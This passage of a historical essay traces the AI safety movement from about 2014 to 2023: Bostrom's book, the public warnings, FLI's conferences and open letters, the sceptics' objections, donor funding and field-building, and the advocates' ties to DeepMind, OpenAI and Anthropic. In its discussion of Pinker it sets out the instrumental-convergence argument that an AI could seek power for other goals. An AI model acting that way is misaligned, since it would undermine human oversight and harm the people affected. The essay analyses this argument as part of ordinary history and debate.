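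Critics doubted both parts of the fraction. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading of the book, found surprisingly little evidence that technologies improve much faster when people spend more on them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, thought that further progress might become exponentially harder until it stalled. He suggested that human intelligence might face the same limit, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their bigger brains. Robin Hanson repeated his 2008 objection that no single project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

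Brundage thought Bostrom had not settled the question, and that seems right. The whale example shows only that size is not enough, and nobody had claimed it was. AI has improved enormously since 2015 as companies have spent more on computing, so any wall must be well beyond where Bengio's readers might have expected it. Grace's and Hanson's points are about how fast AI will improve once it does most of the research, and progress before then does not settle that. Brundage also found the last chapters thin on policy. Bostrom recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but said little about which were which.

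### Hawking, Musk and Gates

At least one of the famous warnings from this period appeared before Bostrom's book. In *Stephen Hawking*, published in The Independent on 1 May 2014, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) used the release of a Johnny Depp film about AI to warn that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They cited Good and Vinge but not Bostrom's book, and named FHI, MIRI and the Cambridge centre among the few places doing serious research on the problem. Three of the article's four authors were advisers to the Cambridge centre, as the University of Cambridge (2014) pointed out a few days later. The article is therefore good evidence of the advocates' influence, but not of the book's.

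On 3 August 2014 Musk tweeted that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk*. *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014) reported the next day that Musk gave the warning after reading the book. He already had some interest in the subject, having invested in Vicarious, a company that hoped to match human intelligence in vision, language and movement.

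In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. He was answering a question about the software he used to speak, but the remark made headlines around the world. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) also quotes his reason, that AI would "take off on its own" and redesign itself faster and faster. This is Good's argument, which Hawking had already used in May.

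Gates also expressed concern on 28 January 2015, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. He expected machines to be useful for a few decades before their intelligence became a worry, and said that he agreed with "Elon Musk and some others". Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) noted that a week before the session he had said he was not trying to slow anything down. He did not name *Superintelligence* in the session, though he may already have read it. By April he had told an interviewer that he would "highly recommend" the book, as the Future of Humanity Institute reported, and he recommended it again in June 2016.

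The book's clearest effect on the public came through Musk, who had a large audience and later donated $10 million to AI safety research.

### Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did more to win over researchers. Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark founded it with three others, and it launched publicly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 24 May 2014, with the actor Alan Alda as moderator (Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*). Tegmark thought people had spent too long arguing about how worried to be. In his later book *Life 3.0* (quoted by SuperSummary), he described the aim as moving the conversation "from worrying to working" by agreeing on research that could start at once.

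FLI therefore invited AI researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee that included all three founders of DeepMind, the researchers who wrote the leading AI textbook, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel in 2009. Invited researchers could see that colleagues were behind the event. Tallinn, FLI and the Cambridge centre provided the money and organisation.

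Between 70 and 80 people came, depending on who was counting. Unlike the AAAI panel, the conference brought academics and company researchers together with the advocates, among them Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser. The organisers left superintelligence until late in the programme:

- The Saturday covered law, economics and the outlook for AI, followed by a session on jobs.
- On Sunday morning speakers discussed how and when people might build human-level AI. The programme asked them to leave machines' goals and ethics for later.
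- On Sunday afternoon Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Yudkowsky and Vinge then joined Shane Legg of DeepMind on the panel.
- Monday morning was about legal liability and autonomous weapons.

Each of the first two days also had two hours of "free play" and discussion on the beach.

FLI wanted researchers to speak candidly, so it invited no reporters and barred anyone from publishing another person's remarks without permission. Most press coverage of the subject consisted of frightening headlines, and a professor who admitted to some concern about superintelligence could easily end up in one. But the secrecy also left outsiders to guess what had changed at the conference. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a furious attack on other journalists' coverage,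 complained that the organisers would not even release a complete list of attendees.

### A letter anyone could sign

Shortly after the conference, FLI published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of FHI drafted it, so two of the three drafters came from advocates' institutes. Even so, the letter does not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control. It describes AI's successes, calls its potential benefits huge, and recommends research on how to gain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". People who build AI could not easily object to the letter's firmest demand, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

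The letter's drafters seem to have toned down the newspaper article that Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek had written eight months earlier. Both texts state that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, and that nobody can predict what people might achieve with AI's help. The article then warned that AI might be the last event in human history, while the letter said that research would be worthwhile. The longer document that accompanied the letter had a section on superintelligence, but this was one of many topics, including privacy and employment.

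The letter's wording let people sign for opposite reasons. Yudkowsky signed, and so did Bengio, who by the end of January was explaining why an intelligence explosion might never happen. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun of Facebook, the head of Nvidia, and Oren Etzioni, who soon became a prominent critic of the advocates. Selman told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria about superintelligence, which was "not that big of a worry for us". It produced alarming headlines instead, as the AAAI panel's attempt at reassurance had in 2009. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had concentrated on superintelligence at all.

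Nearly everyone at the conference had signed the letter by the time it ended, according to *2015*, FLI's review of the year (Conn, 2015). The Future of Humanity Institute soon counted more than 5,000 signatures. The total was close to 7,000 when AAAI's *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter later that year, and FLI's page now lists 11,251.

Those numbers are evidence that researchers had become willing to sign alongside the advocates, which few would have done in 2009, but they are almost no evidence of how many feared superintelligence. Supporters have sometimes missed this difference. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) cites this letter and others like it as proof of a "broad consensus" on the importance of dealing with present and future AI risks, and compares people who reject the risks with those who deny climate change, a comparison the letter is too mild to support.

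### Musk's $10 million

Musk announced on 15 January that he would give FLI $10 million for research. He had been worried about AI since at least the previous August, and he had told the conference about the gift before FLI published the letter. In his statement, he nevertheless presented himself as following the experts. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he agreed with them (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). The researchers' support probably made the gift easier to explain, and gave FLI people to fund.

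FLI asked for proposals and received nearly 300. On 1 July it announced that 37 research groups would share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy, an average of roughly $190,000 each. This first round was about thirteen times the Singularity Institute's budget for 2009. Brundage reports that $1.5 million of Musk's donation was going to a centre that Bostrom would lead.

Much of the work did not depend on the idea of superintelligence. *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015) describes one project on who should pay when an autonomous machine harms someone, and another on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, so that people could discover, for example, that a profitable trading program was breaking the law. Dewey, who ran the grants for FLI, compared most AI researchers to engineers making a nuclear reactor more efficient,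 and he wanted to pay for a few safety engineers.

Sceptics could take this money without changing their minds. Tegmark's approach therefore gave academics a respectable reason to work on AI safety, but FLI had no guarantee that they would work on the part that worried its founders. FLI also used its new contacts for other causes. In July more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed its letter against autonomous weapons, and by the end of the year its allies had spoken to British members of parliament and at a United Nations event.

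### Why researchers had changed their minds

Selman, who co-chaired the AAAI panel in 2009 and helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, explained the change in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the session on that subject. He wrote that researchers in 2009 saw no great urgency and thought the warnings, which came from outside the field, were alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

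Selman put machine perception first among the causes. For fifty years researchers had written programs for planning and reasoning on the assumption that another system would identify what was in front of the program, but no system could do so reliably. By Selman's account, Stanley, the robot car that won a desert race in 2005, drove more or less blind. Once computers could recognise images and speech, the earlier work on planning suddenly became useful. Selman also listed data from ordinary people online, unprecedented investment by companies like Google and Baidu, and the success of neural networks, an idea from the 1980s that had needed vastly more data and computing power.

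The list includes neither Bostrom's book nor any other argument from the advocates. This is some of the best evidence that progress in AI, rather than persuasion, changed researchers' minds, especially because Selman was speaking at the advocates' own conference. It is still one expert's impression, with no survey behind it. Selman also told the audience that researchers had no consensus on what to do about human-level AI. The advocates offered them a letter to sign and grants to apply for. Researchers would probably have become more concerned without FLI, but it is less clear that anyone else would have organised them so quickly.

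The field quickly moved past the doubts Selman expressed at the time. In his slides, he asked whether a machine could understand the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam", which requires working out that "it" refers to the table. Language models now do this easily. He also told Popular Science that fundamental barriers might keep computers from becoming great programmers or great mathematicians, but they have since become both.

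### The Asilomar principles

FLI held its second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, the Californian site that the AAAI panel had used. The conference ended with a list of principles for developing AI. The signatories again included people on both sides of the argument, such as LeCun and Bengio. This time FLI got the word "superintelligence" into the text.

*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reproduces two of the relevant principles. One is that, "there being no consensus", people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. This principle neither predicts superintelligence nor rules it out. The other is that people should develop superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and for all humanity rather than one state or organisation.

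The second principle comes almost word for word from *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote in his "common good principle", which Brundage quotes, that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and "in the service of widely shared ideals". The Asilomar version adds "ethical" and the clause about states and organisations. This is one of the clearest examples of an advocate's idea passing into a document that leading AI researchers signed.

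Evidence that the principle changed anything is harder to find. Any company can say that its work benefits humanity, and the principle does not specify who should judge. It also allows someone to build superintelligence, which FLI later campaigned to prohibit. In IEEE Spectrum's interview *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, Tegmark said that he did not want to slow down AI research, only to speed up research on safety. Six years after Asilomar, FLI's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* quoted another of the principles, which calls for planning and managing advanced AI with great care, and said that nobody was doing this.

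### The sceptics

Many clever people thought that worrying about superintelligence was a mistake. The best-known objection came from Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel who was running AI research at Baidu. In 2015 he compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a very distant problem that nobody can yet do anything useful about.

The danger's distance is a weak reason to wait, because if it is forty years off and the solution will take fifty, people should start now. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey hostile to such arguments, quote a reply that improves on Ng's Mars comparison. According to the reply, nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies are already spending huge sums on more capable AI, which is more like planning to move everyone there without considering what they will breathe. Progress since 2015 has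 also made the danger look much closer.

Ng's other, stronger point was that the future was too uncertain for useful work. The computer scientist Michael Littman similarly compared early safety research to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Early safety research has had mixed results since then. Researchers developed the technique of training AI on human feedback before any language model was very capable, and companies came to depend on it. MIRI's work on logic has had much less effect on how anyone builds AI.

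The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 2014 that people worried about AI had confused real advances in one part of the field with the huge task of building "sentient volitional intelligence". His point about narrow advances was fair at the time, because a program that labels photographs can do little else, but it no longer holds now that single systems write software, prove theorems and hold conversations. He was wrong to make sentience a requirement, because the advocates' argument depends on a system pursuing goals effectively, not on whether it feels anything. Price had already answered this sort of objection in 2013 by pointing out that an automated furniture factory would be just as dangerous if it couldn't do philosophy.

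Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argued in 2015 that people who fear AI are projecting the psychology of dominant males onto machines. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and it does not imply a desire to rule. He argued that humans have both because they evolved by competing with one another, but that engineers have no reason to build that desire into a machine.

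Bostrom would agree with most of Pinker's argument, since the orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. His reply was instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine could seek power because it is useful for other goals, even if it didn't enjoy power. Pinker's argument is therefore a good answer to fears of evil robots, but it doesn't address indifferent ones. It has also weakened with time, because engineers now train models on an enormous quantity of human writing, which makes the contrast between evolved and designed minds less clear. Pinker still raises a good question about how strongly the usefulness of power would affect a system that also had other aims. He was still arguing with the advocates in 2026.

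Michael Shermer, the founder of Skeptic magazine, objected that every doomsday story needs a long chain of events, and that there is no apocalypse if any one of them fails to happen. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of about 33%. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of disaster, but a 33% chance is still frightening. There may also be several routes to the same disaster, so blocking one may not prevent it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI is already harmful, which does not address Shermer's objection.

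Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and essayist, took a different approach in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He disputed several of the premises, but his most memorable criticism was of the believers. He argued that the idea flatters programmers by making their talent the most important force in the universe, and offers them something very like a religion, with an apocalypse and a chance of eternal life. He suggested that a sensible person may reject a clever argument that leads to such a strange conclusion, even before finding the mistake.

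The advocates reply that people can believe a true thing for bad reasons. They are right, but Cegłowski's point is still useful to someone who cannot check the argument and has to decide how far to trust the people making it. His point was more convincing when most of those people knew each other from the same blogs. The same method can also be used against people who doubt the danger. Yampolskiy points out that AI developers have careers and fortunes that depend on the danger being small, and that many people would hate to think a machine could surpass them. He also discounts the opinions of business executives and of AI researchers who do not specialise in safety. By that standard, the advocates could not cite the support of Musk, Gates or most of the people who signed the open letter.

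In 2017 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, criticised the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could overtake people. He thought of it as many abilities that vary independently, and on this view "smarter than humans" has no definite meaning. A calculator is already superhuman at arithmetic and a squirrel remembers where it has buried thousands of nuts, but nobody would call either smarter than a person overall.

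This is a good objection to careless talk about machines with an IQ of 10,000. It does not affect a definition based on tasks, because an AI could beat the best people at essentially every cognitive task without having more of any single quantity. Price advised people to stop asking what intelligence is and look at what it does, especially how well it lets its owner control the world. Kelly also expected machines to be specialists, each kind good at different things. On this point the evidence has gone against him, because the same general-purpose models have improved at law, mathematics and programming together. But they remain uneven and can still fail at jobs that seem easier than the ones they do brilliantly, so people may find it hard to agree on whether a particular system meets the definition.

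## 2010 to 2022: donors, careers and the AI companies

The sceptics did little to slow the funding. Between 2010 and 2022, a few rich donors turned concern about superintelligence into a profession with salaries, fellowships and career advisers. Some of these donors also helped to found or finance DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which later built some of the most capable AI in the world.

### From Thiel and Tallinn to Open Philanthropy

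MIRI's donor list, *Top Contributors*, is a rough guide to who funded the early field. Last updated in April 2026, it credits Peter Thiel's foundation with $1,627,000 and Jaan Tallinn with $1,631,447. Thiel seems to have stopped giving to AI safety after 2015, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. Tallinn kept giving, but increasingly through two grant-making bodies, first the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and then the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Including what those two bodies gave MIRI would bring his total to as much as $6.1 million.

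Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has given MIRI $15.9 million, more than any other donor. It mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It grew out of GiveWell, and Holden Karnofsky, MIRI's most thorough critic, ran it.

Karnofsky explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) how this had happened. He had known the argument since 2007 but was put off because hardly anyone with relevant expertise seemed worried. He guessed that the experts had good reasons they weren't bothering to explain, and he thought the difference between tools and agents might be one. He then got to know AI researchers, watched the reception of Bostrom's book and heard reports of the Puerto Rico conference. By 2016 he believed that no field had the relevant expertise. The risks were not clearly relevant to any problem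 that researchers expected to face soon, and they did not fit naturally into any branch of computer science. Much of the attention they had received came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

This was a good reason to stop drawing conclusions from the experts' silence, but it was not evidence that the danger was real. Karnofsky admitted that he might have been wrong to change his mind. He had also become more willing to back projects that give no early sign of whether they are working, partly from reading about philanthropists who had succeeded mainly by thinking hard. Even so, this is one of the best-documented cases of the advocates persuading someone. Karnofsky had started as a well-informed critic, he cited the book and the conference as influences himself, and his new view was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund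 the field.

The grants grew quickly. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)*. The next year it gave MIRI $3.75 million more over three years. The Future of Humanity Institute received $1,995,425 in March 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), and £13.3 million a year later. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. It also gave OpenAI $30 million, eight times its 2017 grant to MIRI.

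Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had made a fortune from his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that the fund had given AI safety projects about $32 million by August. FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund closed. Recipients had to return many of the later donations, and a court convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

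### Checking the half-billion

The best-known estimate of the total comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and one of the advocates' most persistent critics. In a review of 2023's AI news for Techdirt, she wrote that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into the field since 2014. By her count, the money came mainly from Open Philanthropy, followed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants. The figure covers work on risks from advanced AI, such as extinction, but not on nearer concerns such as privacy, fairness, disinformation and jobs.

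Grant records roughly support her. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, whose writer favours more spending of this kind, gives these totals:

| Funder | Spending on AI safety |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | about $336 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $53 million |
| FTX Future Fund | about $32 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $10 million |

They add up to about $431 million. The true total is slightly smaller because the Long-Term Future Fund got around 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022, so some money is counted twice. Half a billion dollars is therefore a little high but roughly right.

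The agreement between the two estimates is only limited support for them, however, because both depend on the funders' public records. Weiss-Blatt may also have drawn on the overview, since her list of excluded topics matches its list almost word for word. She also used a list of donations kept by Vipul Naik. Manifund, which uses the same list in its grants database, repeats Naik's warning that the data are preliminary and not completely vetted.

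Weiss-Blatt later raised her estimate to more than $1 billion. In a post saved in *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks, she explained that the earlier figure had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. This addition is harder to defend as a measure of spending, because money the institute still holds can pay for influence later but has not yet done so. The institute had received an enormous gift in cryptocurrency, but the overview estimates that its AI safety grants in 2024 came to only about $5 million.

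Half a billion dollars was a large sum for a field that had run on a few hundred thousand a year, but it was small beside other spending on AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial-Intelligence Programs and Research* (2018) found that nine wealthy donors had given more than that to AI non-profits of all kinds in under four years, including $125 million from Paul Allen to his own institute in Seattle. Some gifts may be counted in both totals. Investors had put more than $11 billion into OpenAI alone by the time of the overview. The advocates' donors had too little money to buy control of AI research, but enough to fund nearly everyone who studied one neglected question.

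The sums have since grown well beyond those in Weiss-Blatt's first estimate. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025 and forecasts $1 billion for 2026.

### Making a profession

In 2012, a student who accepted the advocates' argument had almost nowhere to apply for a job. Donors tried to change this through field-building, or spending on careers, courses, fellowships and meetings to create a profession. They hoped that experts would already be in place when companies and governments needed them.

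Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives a precedent from the end of the Cold War. Before most politicians knew of the problem, two American foundations paid for a task force on the danger of Soviet nuclear weapons going astray. Ash Carter and others wrote its report and presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that one foundation's president had arranged. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect". He and Lugar introduced a bill that year, which Carter helped to draft, and it provided hundreds of millions of dollars to secure the weapons.

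The effort to build a similar group of experts on AI began with career advice. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers advisory group, named AI the world's most pressing problem in 2016, according to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*. In *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, Karnofsky suggested that people focus on getting very good at something useful, such as managing projects. Years later they might work at an AI company with no ties to effective altruism, where, as valued employees, they would have a say on important questions. On this theory, a donor could influence a company by helping its future staff early in their careers.

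Small grants helped people move from one career step to the next. The median grant from the Long-Term Future Fund was about $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's median, which suited somebody who needed a few months to learn a subject or write a first paper. *A qualitative case for LTFF* estimates that $1 million pays for about ten years of one person's work, split between career changes and independent research. Open Philanthropy began an annual AI fellowship in 2018. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of Horizon fellows. Horizon fellows have since worked for the Senate Commerce Committee and the RAND Corporation.

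Newcomers could publish on online forums, where established members could notice them. Readers could use forecasts of when powerful AI might arrive to judge how urgent the work was. Prizes, such as the AI Alignment Prize that began in late 2017, rewarded people for working on problems the community had chosen. A student could therefore find the argument, research questions, early readers and a first salary in the same network.

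Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined this network in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They made a descriptive study of how its members persuade, recruit and produce research, rather than an experiment or a survey, and they looked at four sites:

- online community-building, through forums and career advice
- AI forecasting
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

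They concluded that effective altruists, people who study existential risk and others with overlapping interests had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. In their account, the community's research gives people a reason to join, and these recruits then produce more research of the same kind and carry its ideas into companies, universities and government.

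The study describes a plausible mechanism but does not measure its strength. That would require following people who read the same forums and joined student groups but then lost interest, or comparing them with engineers who came to worry about AI without meeting any advocates. If a network recruits people who find an argument convincing, pays them to work on it and publishes their papers, their agreement is weaker evidence for the argument than agreement among people who judged it independently. A shared culture does not make a belief false, however, since climate scientists also have conferences, fellowships and favourite journals.

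Members of the community said little in reply. When a reader posted the paper's introduction on LessWrong, it drew three comments, none of which disputed the findings. One commenter complained about the large blocks of text and could not work out the main point. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, responded more substantially to a similar map of the movement by Weiss-Blatt. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, quotes him calling the reality "more fragmented and less sinister", and notes that the hundreds of groups on the map use similar language but do not necessarily coordinate. Ahmed and colleagues' claim does not require coordination, though, because people who read the same essays and apply to the same funders can end up thinking alike anyway.

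The network clearly placed people in AI companies, academia, think tanks and the federal government, and the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a decade of spending that created this pipeline of talent. Evidence that those people changed the course of AI is harder to find. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, thought the community had shaped public debate but had done nothing to slow the technology.

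### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg started DeepMind with a third co-founder in 2010, the year they met Thiel through the Singularity Summit. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* reports that Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, who became the company's first investor. It describes DeepMind as the first AI company with the stated mission of building artificial general intelligence, which it defines as an AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. Tallinn also invested early, according to Longterm Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn*. These links show that the advocates supplied contacts and money, but not that Hassabis and Legg got their ambition from the advocates.

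The warnings themselves played a part in OpenAI's founding. Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed its launch as a non-profit in 2015, a year after Musk recommended Bostrom's book. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes OpenAI's mission as building safe AI and spreading the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. But the founders did not follow the advocates' advice on everything. At first they stressed distributing AI broadly, whereas Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent accidents and misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

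OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support of $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for more work on alignment. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what OpenAI did with the money. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, an organisation at the front of the field would have far more influence over the outcome than one that only studied the risks.

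Open Philanthropy and OpenAI already had close ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant. Readers could therefore allow for the conflict of interest, though they could not know from the disclosure whether a funder with fewer friends at OpenAI would have made the same decision.

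Around the end of 2020 the Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million. In 2022 the team from FTX and Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, led the next round. Christiano left OpenAI at about the same time as the Amodeis and started the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, where he works on its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, according to Clearer Thinking. Anthropic's ties to the advocates are closer than those of the other two companies, because they include its founders and the lead investors in both early rounds.

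### Did the warnings start the race?

Critics, including some effective altruists, have accused the advocates of helping to start the race that they warned about. The charge depends on four claims:

1. The advocates convinced certain founders and investors that superintelligence was possible and would matter enormously.
2. Those people founded or financed AI companies partly for that reason.
3. Their companies made powerful AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would have.
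4. Competition then pushed other companies to hurry.

The evidence that advocates persuaded these people is good in some cases and thin in others. Longterm Wiki traces Tallinn's commitment to Yudkowsky's influence in 2009, before Tallinn invested in DeepMind or Anthropic. Musk also praised Bostrom's book before OpenAI was founded. The evidence is weaker for Thiel. Karnofsky thought in 2012 that Thiel's Summit talk showed he disagreed with the Singularity Institute, and Thiel could have backed DeepMind simply because it was a promising company.

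The investments did take place, but an investor can both fear a technology and hope to profit from it. Their importance is hard to judge from their size. Open Philanthropy's $30 million is less than 0.3% of the more than $11 billion that OpenAI had raised from investors by the time of the funding overview. Early money usually matters more than its share of the total suggests, because a company with no product has few other sources of funding. But OpenAI already had other large backers when Open Philanthropy made its grant, and Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the grant partly because of them.

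Some of the advocates' spending on safety may also have helped the companies sell AI. Researchers concerned about alignment helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback, which made chatbots much better at doing what users ask. The technique can make a model safer to talk to, but it can also bring in money to build more powerful models. A commenter on *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* argued that AI companies pay for some safety research because AI has to be steerable to be useful, and worried that such work might increase the danger.

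Competition between AI companies sped up. *Timeline of AI safety* describes the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 as the trigger for an "arms race" between OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Microsoft and Google brought out their own chatbots in February 2023.

The usual reply is that others would have built the technology anyway. Musk has given much the same reason for taking part in the race himself. The argument has considerable merit. Bart Selman credited the progress up to 2015 to things such as data and computing power, and the advocates had supplied very little of these. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Someone would very likely have turned it into a powerful language model even if the Singularity Institute had never existed.

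But the reply makes a better case that powerful AI would have come eventually than that it would have come just as soon. Google had much of the same technology as OpenAI and still released its chatbot after ChatGPT, which suggests that OpenAI brought the public race forward by at least some months, and perhaps by years. Nobody has a good way to tell which, because nobody can observe what would have happened without OpenAI.

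The reply is also awkward for donors who backed OpenAI. Open Philanthropy justified its grant by arguing that OpenAI might become an "extraordinarily important organization". If another company would have done the same things at the same time, a seat on OpenAI's board was worth much less. A donor can consistently believe that a company affects how safely AI arrives but not when it arrives. That position became harder to defend after ChatGPT, because OpenAI was now best known for releasing a product before its rivals did.

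Asked about the grant in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky said the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early time. He acknowledged that some people thought OpenAI had been bad for the world. A commenter on the effective altruists' forum wrote that research to make AI more capable was probably the most dangerous thing anyone could fund.

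An earlier start also had benefits by the advocates' own standards. It gave alignment researchers real systems to study, and gave the public and governments something to react to while AI was still fairly weak. Whether that was worth the lost time depends on how much researchers learned from those systems, and Yudkowsky and Carlsmith disagree about the same issue in their dispute over the "first critical try". The evidence supports a modest version of the charge, which is that the advocates' network gave three leading companies useful early help and probably hastened the race by an unknown amount.

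By 2026 money was also flowing in the opposite direction. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give about $250 million to the field in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. TNW notes that the new money originates from the same few AI companies, whether it comes through founders, employees or corporate budgets. A fall in those companies' value could therefore reduce funding for people who want them to slow down.

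## 2023 to early 2025: open letters, governments and a setback

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked every AI company to stop training anything stronger. Over the next two years, heads of government began to discuss catastrophic risks from AI, and California's legislature passed a bill backed by the advocates, but the governor vetoed it. In February 2025 the American vice-president told an international summit on AI that he had not come to talk about safety.

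### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March, but FLI published it a week later. In it, FLI called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the labs could not arrange it quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. FLI also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, and liability for harm caused by AI.

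OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" developers might need independent review before training future systems. FLI quoted this and replied that the point had come. Its language was far more alarming than in its 2015 letter. FLI asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also asked about propaganda and jobs, so someone who worried only about those could still sign.

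According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. Somebody shared it online before the embargo ended, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and FLI had 27,565 by 5 May. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, that March. Bart Selman also signed, eight years after saying that superintelligence was not much of a worry.

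Three DeepMind researchers were among the letter's prominent signatories, but the leading companies mostly did not sign. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how some researchers who study the present harms of AI objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative ones.

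No company paused, and Google was training its Gemini model throughout the next six months. Nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in that time, but only because OpenAI had not started on its successor and its rivals were still catching up. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the letter made headlines but had no effect on the industry's pace.

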